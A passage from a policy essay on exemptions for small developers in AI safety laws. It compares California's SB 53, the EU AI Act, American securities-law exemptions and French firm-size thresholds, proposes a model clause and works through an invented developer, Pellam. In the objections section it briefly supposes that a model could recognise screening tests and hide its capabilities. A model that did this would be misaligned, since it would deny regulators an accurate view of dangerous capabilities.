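| Training compute of best model | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Distance behind the leader | 9 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Market share | 0.6% | 0.08% | 12% |
| **California's SB 53** | Exempt | Exempt | Full duties |
| **EU presumption of systemic risk** | Applies | Applies | Applies |
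| **Within a year of the frontier** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **More than 10% of the market** | No | No | Yes |

SB 53 and the market share test both pick out only C, while the frontier test picks out the other two. So in California, C has the heaviest duties even though its model is the weakest, and B, which has the strongest model, has none.

If California lowered its compute threshold to the European figure, its law would cover both A and B. But A would become a large frontier developer because its revenue is above $500 million, while B would have only the lighter duties despite having the better model.

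B is also close enough to the present threshold for a measurement error to matter. Suppose its engineers calculated the total of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> by assuming that the chips ran at 38% of capacity. If the true figure was 48%, the model took about 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is over the threshold, so B has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model. B supplied the figure itself, so there was no equivalent of a customs officer to notice the error.

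The EU test covers all three, but C has a good argument for an exception. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, C's 18-month lag gives its model one thirty-second of the leader's time horizon. If the leader's model can manage 27-hour tasks, C's can manage tasks of about 50 minutes, so C could argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. C would support that argument with capability tests, which the compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

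Errors in those tests could change the frontier result for A. If testers measured the leader's horizon correctly but got A's wrong by a factor of 2.3, they would misjudge A's distance from the frontier by a little over four months. A's true distance could then be anywhere from about five to 13 months, so it could fall on either side of the one-year limit. B would still be within a year of the frontier, and C would still be outside it.

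The market share result depends on the denominator, as it does in trade. Under the American threshold of 50% of all sales, none of the three would be covered. The European method would compare A only with other exempt developers. If all exempt developers, including A, sold $1.2 billion of AI models, A's share would be 50%, and it would lose its exemption under a 47% threshold despite having 0.6% of the whole market.

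AI has no equivalent of a customs service to supply either denominator. Each developer knows its own sales, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers that publish their models' weights may not know how many people use those models. The EU's AI Act counts customers instead of calculating shares. When officials decide whether to designate a model, they consider, among other criteria, whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

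The relative and absolute capability tests give the same result for A and B at first. If the same trend holds, A's model has a horizon of about 4.8 hours and B's about 8.5 hours, so both developers are within a year of the frontier and would exceed an absolute threshold of four hours. But if neither releases a new model, A drops out of the frontier category after three months and B after six, while both stay over the absolute threshold.

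## How an AI exemption could fail to end, and how a clause could end it

In California and New York, a developer loses its exemption automatically, without an official having to decide. But the exemption can still last long after it has stopped making sense. Officials may never learn how much the developer has grown, or the threshold may be set at the wrong level. The developer may also stay below the threshold on purpose, and a later law can remove the duties it would have faced above it. Legislators can write clauses that guard against most of these problems, but each has a drawback.

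### Figures that nobody collects

A developer below California's compute threshold sends the state nothing, so officials have no record of its growth. The act encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models but does not require it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Other exemptions for small firms also leave officials with less information. For example, American businesses with ten or fewer employees are partly exempt from keeping logs of workplace injuries, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Without those logs, it is harder to tell whether small workplaces are safe enough to deserve the exemption.

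A law could exempt small developers from the expensive duties but still require them to register before starting any training run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold used in Europe. They would then report their compute, spending, revenue, owners and test results on a short form. If the form took 20 hours to complete at $150 an hour, it would cost $3,000, compared with the $1 million a year assumed earlier for a full compliance programme.

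Some developers would not register. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with compulsory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. Developers would have a stronger reason to register if the exemption depended on it, so that an unregistered developer had to meet every duty from the day it started training. Because that would be harsh on a small laboratory that had never heard of the rule, the regulator could give first offenders a month to register before fining them.

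### Thresholds that are out of date

California's Department of Technology can recommend a new threshold, but only the Legislature can adopt it. *More on SB 53* advises exempt companies to plan as though their exemption will narrow or end once legislators have the political will. A disaster might create that will. Without one, legislators have little reason to reopen a hard-won compromise, even as better training methods make a fixed compute threshold obsolete.

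A statute could let the regulator move the figure in either direction, as the EU does, and also specify what happens if the regulator does nothing. For example, the registration figure could halve every 16 months, to match the past rate of gains in algorithmic efficiency. It would fall from 10<sup>25</sup> operations in January 2027 to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in May 2028 and 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in September 2029. Brundage and colleagues also want any audit threshold to be open to change, because a measure that works now may not work in a year.

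As the figure fell and hardware became cheaper, more university groups and small firms, most of them harmless, would have to register. They would have to do little more than file the form, and a schedule published years ahead would at least be predictable.

### Thresholds that rise, and exemptions that replace one another

Companies also lobby for higher thresholds, as opponents of SB 53 did. Congress meant one exemption in American securities law to be temporary, and that exemption's history suggests how such pressure can weaken a time limit.

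In 2012, Congress created the "emerging growth company", a status for businesses that have recently sold shares to the public. These companies can disclose less about executive pay and provide two years of audited accounts instead of three when they first sell shares. They also do not need an outside auditor's report on their internal controls, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, sets out the current rules. The status ends on the earliest of these dates:

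- the last day of a financial year in which the company has at least $1.235 billion in revenue
- the last day of the financial year following the fifth anniversary of its first public sale of shares
- the day on which it has issued more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt, meaning debt that cannot turn into shares, within three years
- the day on which it becomes a "large accelerated filer", which normally requires outside investors to hold at least $700 million of its shares halfway through its financial year.

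Fast-growing companies usually meet the test based on outside investors' shares before they meet the others. *Disclosure, Firm Growth, and the JOBS Act* (Divakaruni and Jones, 2021) identified 523 companies that went public with the status and found that the median exemption lasted only two years, mainly because of this test. New companies rarely met the revenue or debt tests.

Slower-growing companies keep emerging growth status until the five-year limit. According to WTW's *Companies losing emerging growth status face an increase in pay disclosures* (2024), American exchanges had more than 700 new listings in 2019 and 2020, and many of those companies had still not passed any of the size tests that would have ended their status sooner.

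Even then, a company may keep much of the relief by qualifying as a "smaller reporting company", according to *The EGC Transition*, a guide by the law firm Dechert. Such a company still does not need the auditor's report if it has less than $100 million in revenue and outside investors hold less than $700 million of its shares.

The exemption from that report began as a delay. Congress introduced the requirement in 2002, and the SEC repeatedly postponed it for the smallest companies until Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. A 2019 bill, described in Audit Analytics' *Evolution of SOX 404 Disclosures for EGCs*, would have let companies with average revenue below $50 million keep the exemption after their five years. The bill did not pass, but in 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in revenue.

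In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger change. The proposal would raise the $700 million threshold to $2 billion and give all companies below it the lighter duties, with no time limit. Newly listed companies would have those duties for at least five years, however large they were. About 81% of reporting companies would qualify for the lighter duties. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that Congress designed a temporary ramp and that the SEC would make the lighter duties "the permanent default". The change was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

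There is a good case for the higher threshold. The SEC set the old one in 2005, and it would be $3.85 billion if it had risen with the S&P 500. Companies below $2 billion also account for only 6.5% of the value of shares that outside investors hold. Removing the time limit is harder to justify, because a company that never reached $2 billion could then keep the relief for ever.

The SEC has also widened its definition of a small investment adviser, raising the limit from $25 million in managed assets to $1 billion, as Almazora (2026) reported in November in *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs*. The share of registered advisers that count as small rises from about 3% to two-thirds. The change does not exempt any of them, but it may make future exemptions easier to justify, because the SEC must consider the effects on small advisers when it writes new rules.

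An AI law could provide that any increase in an exemption threshold expires after a year unless the regulator renews it and publishes the names of the developers it exempts. The law could also bar a developer whose exemption period has ended from any other size-based relief from the same duties. Both provisions would also hinder justified changes, and a later legislature could repeal them.

### Developers that stay below the threshold

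French firms that reached 50 employees had to take on many new duties, including setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, sharing profits with staff, and sending the government monthly details of their employment contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how firms responded.

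Far fewer manufacturers had 50 employees than 49. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests the rule was keeping some of the better ones from growing.

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties on firms above the threshold cost those firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most. Small firms gained because wages fell and the duties did not apply to them, so they had a reason to defend the threshold.

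In a later summary for the Banque de France, Garicano and colleagues call the 50-employee threshold by far the most important of its kind in France. Van Reenen, Philippe Aghion and Antonin Bergeaud have since found that firms just below it are also less likely to innovate.

Some firms may have reported 49 employees when they had more. The drop at 50 is clearer in the tax records, where firms report their own headcount, than in payroll data. The gap could also arise because the two sources count staff differently, but an AI regulator that relies on developers' own figures should expect some to be false.

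Companies also avoid the American share-value threshold. Divakaruni and Jones found that some emerging growth companies kept the value of outside investors' shares just below $700 million. Companies close to the threshold were more likely to buy back their own shares in the six months before the test day. Companies without the exemption did not cluster just below $700 million.

An AI developer has less reason to limit its sales than a French firm had to stop hiring, because most of the cost of the French duties grew with the number of employees, while much of the cost of AI duties is fixed. Suppose compliance costs $1 million a year and a developer makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. Staying below a $500 million revenue threshold would save money only if the developer gave up less than $5 million in sales, or 1% of the threshold, and few developers would be that close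 to it.

Avoiding a compute threshold can require a much smaller sacrifice. A developer planning a training run of 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could stop 3% early, fall below California's threshold and lose very little capability.

Avoidance would be harder if the law set several tests and meeting any one of them ended the exemption. A developer that trimmed its compute could still lose the exemption because of its spending or its model's capabilities. Officials could also check, at the end of each quarter, how much the developer had spent over the past four quarters. Moving an invoice from December to January would then extend the exemption by three months at most.

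Developers could also divide their work between companies. The state laws count companies under common control together, but this would not stop a large buyer from outsourcing the work to an independent exempt firm. A law could count a training run towards both the company that carries it out and the company that pays for it. If a developer split in two, the law could keep combining the two companies' figures for two years. These rules would lead to more legal disputes, and a charity that funded an independent laboratory might legally become an AI developer.

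France has tried a different remedy. Since 2020, some duties have applied to a firm only after it has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row. A firm can now grow past 50 without taking on those duties immediately, but a five-year delay would be far too long for AI.

### Officials who do not act, and waivers that never expire

Trade officials seldom used their discretion to remove a strong exporter, and some waivers had no end date. An AI exemption should therefore end automatically when a developer's figures cross a threshold, and any waiver should be short and public.

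An automatic rule will sometimes act on a mistaken figure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant exemptions quickly. That would correct mistakes, but it would also give every developer near the threshold a reason to ask for one. Limiting the length and number of these exemptions would contain the problem, though regulators would sometimes have to refuse a developer with a good case.

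### Laws that lapse or give way to other laws

If a safety law expires, every developer becomes exempt. Legislators can avoid this by putting an end date on the exemption but not on the duties. The disadvantage is that outdated duties would stay in force until somebody repealed them.

A state cannot stop Congress from overriding its law. But a federal law that blocks state rules could provide that those rules apply again whenever the federal duties end. Developers would then have to keep track of dormant state laws, and supporters of a single national standard would lose some of the certainty they want.

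### The assembled clause

A clause that combined these remedies might read as follows. The figures are only illustrations.

1. A developer registers before starting a training run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a figure that halves every 16 months unless the regulator changes it. It then reports serious incidents, runs standard screening tests on each new model and files a short form every quarter. An unregistered developer has no exemption.
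2. A registered developer does not have to write a safety framework, commission outside tests or undergo audits for up to 24 months in total.
3. The exemption ends sooner if the developer's group has more than $500 million in AI revenue, or spends more than $500 million on AI, over four quarters. It also ends if one of the developer's models shows a dangerous capability in a screening test.
4. No official has to approve the change. If a developer passes the size threshold, its full duties start three months after the end of the quarter. If a screening test finds a dangerous capability, the developer must protect the model from theft and commission outside tests at once, and it may not publish the weights until the tests are complete. Its other duties start a month later, unless the outside tests show that the screening result was wrong.
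5. The regulator may give each developer one waiver from the size threshold, lasting up to three months. It publishes its reasons on the same day. No more than a tenth of registered developers may have a waiver at any time.
6. A developer that has used its 24 months owes every duty, whatever its size, and cannot claim any other small-company relief from them. A public fund still pays compliance costs above 2% of its yearly spending.
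7. A developer that shrinks gets back its unused months once its AI revenue and AI spending over four quarters have both been below $400 million at the end of two quarters in a row. It cannot return while it has a model with a dangerous capability.

The lower threshold for returning prevents a developer with revenue close to $500 million from moving in and out of the exemption every few months. It follows American securities rules, which generally let a company regain a lighter status only at 80% of the original threshold (EY, 2025). The SEC now proposes to replace that gap with a single threshold and require a company to stay on the other side of it for two years. That would be a long wait for a small, struggling AI developer, so this clause keeps the gap and uses two quarterly checks.

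The 24 months match the median time that companies in Divakaruni and Jones's study kept their status. The five years Congress allowed would be too long for a technology that improves so quickly.

### One developer under the clause

Pellam, an invented company, registers in January 2027, when the clause takes effect. Its AI spending is $40 million in the first quarter of 2027 and $190 million in the first quarter of 2028. Its revenue is lower than its spending throughout.

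| Month | What happens | Pellam's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (January 2027) | Pellam registers and starts a training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Exempt |
| 4 (April 2027) | Screening tests find no dangerous capability | Exempt |
| 15 (March 2028) | AI spending over four quarters reaches $520 million | Exempt, with three months' notice |
| 17 (May 2028) | Pellam cannot find an auditor, and the regulator publishes a three-month waiver | Exempt, still on notice |
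| 18 (June 2028) | The notice period ends and the waiver begins | Exempt |
| 21 (September 2028) | The waiver ends | Full duties from 1 October |
| 30 (June 2029) | After losing customers, Pellam has cut its spending over four quarters to $310 million | Full duties |
| 33 (September 2029) | The total is $240 million, the second below $400 million | Full duties |
| 34 (October 2029) | Pellam regains its exemption, with three months left | Exempt |
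| 35 (November 2029) | A new model, trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, shows that it can attack widely used software | Theft protection and outside tests at once |
| 36 (December 2029) | The outside tests confirm the result | Full duties |

Pellam's spending in November 2029 is less than half the size threshold, so only the capability test covers its new model. If the outside tests cost $900,000, Pellam pays for them itself, because that is below the limit of 2% of its yearly spending, or $4.8 million. Even if the new model had been harmless, the exemption would have expired at the end of December.

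Pellam already had a safety framework and some experience with auditors when it built a dangerous model, because its full duties had begun in October 2028. Those duties might have seemed unnecessary at the time, since none of its models was dangerous yet.

Under California's law, Pellam would never have had any duties, because all its models were below the compute threshold. The EU's rules would have covered it from its first model, unless the Commission made an exception.

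### Objections to the clause

Losing an exemption can reduce a company's investment as well as raise its compliance costs. Divakaruni and Jones found that companies that lost emerging growth status cut spending on physical assets by 19% and on research and development by 14%. A similar cut could set back an AI laboratory. But investors valued these companies more highly relative to their assets afterwards, which suggests that some of the lost investment had been wasteful. The study compares companies near the $700 million threshold and concerns financial disclosure, so it is only a rough guide to AI. Registration, the notice period and the limit on costs would soften the change, but managers would still have to divert time from building models to compliance.

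The prospect of full duties might also deter people from starting AI companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that a start-up unable to afford even a basic audit might not launch a product. The SEC partly blames regulation for a fall in the number of companies filing domestic reports, from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, though private funding also became much easier to find. Under the clause, a new AI developer would at first pay only for registration, incident reports and screening, which largely removes the immediate obstacle. Investors who look further ahead would still consider the 24-month limit.

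That limit would end some exemptions too early. A developer that has harmless models and spends $20 million a year could have to pay up to $400,000 a year for duties that protect nobody. It might stop training its own models and license someone else's, leaving customers with less choice. Exempting harmless developers from the limit would avoid this, but it would rely on the screening tests, and the limit exists partly because those tests may be wrong. The clause would impose some unnecessary compliance costs to reduce the risk of exempting a dangerous model.

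A developer could also run the screening tests badly, or its model could recognise them and hide what it can do. The regulator could repeat a sample of the tests without warning, which would catch careless developers more reliably than deceptive models. The size threshold and the time limit do not depend on test results, so a small developer that passed every test dishonestly would still lose its exemption after 24 months. But at the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time. This delay is the clause's most serious weakness. A shorter limit would reduce it but would also impose full duties on a larger number of harmless developers.

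The regulator would also need skilled staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, while the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Checking a sample of screening tests should be manageable. If 60 developers each released two models a year and the regulator repeated a quarter of the tests, it would run 30 a year. If each test took two people two weeks, the work would total 120 person-weeks, or fewer than three full-time jobs.

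Full audits would be harder to provide. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sudden rise in demand could encourage auditors to cut corners. Incident reports can also be expensive to review. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory cyberattack reporting will cost an American agency billions of dollars over ten years, and they recommend starting with a narrow definition of what companies must report. If the regulator had too few testers at first, it could still collect the quarterly forms and enforce the size threshold and the 24-month limit.
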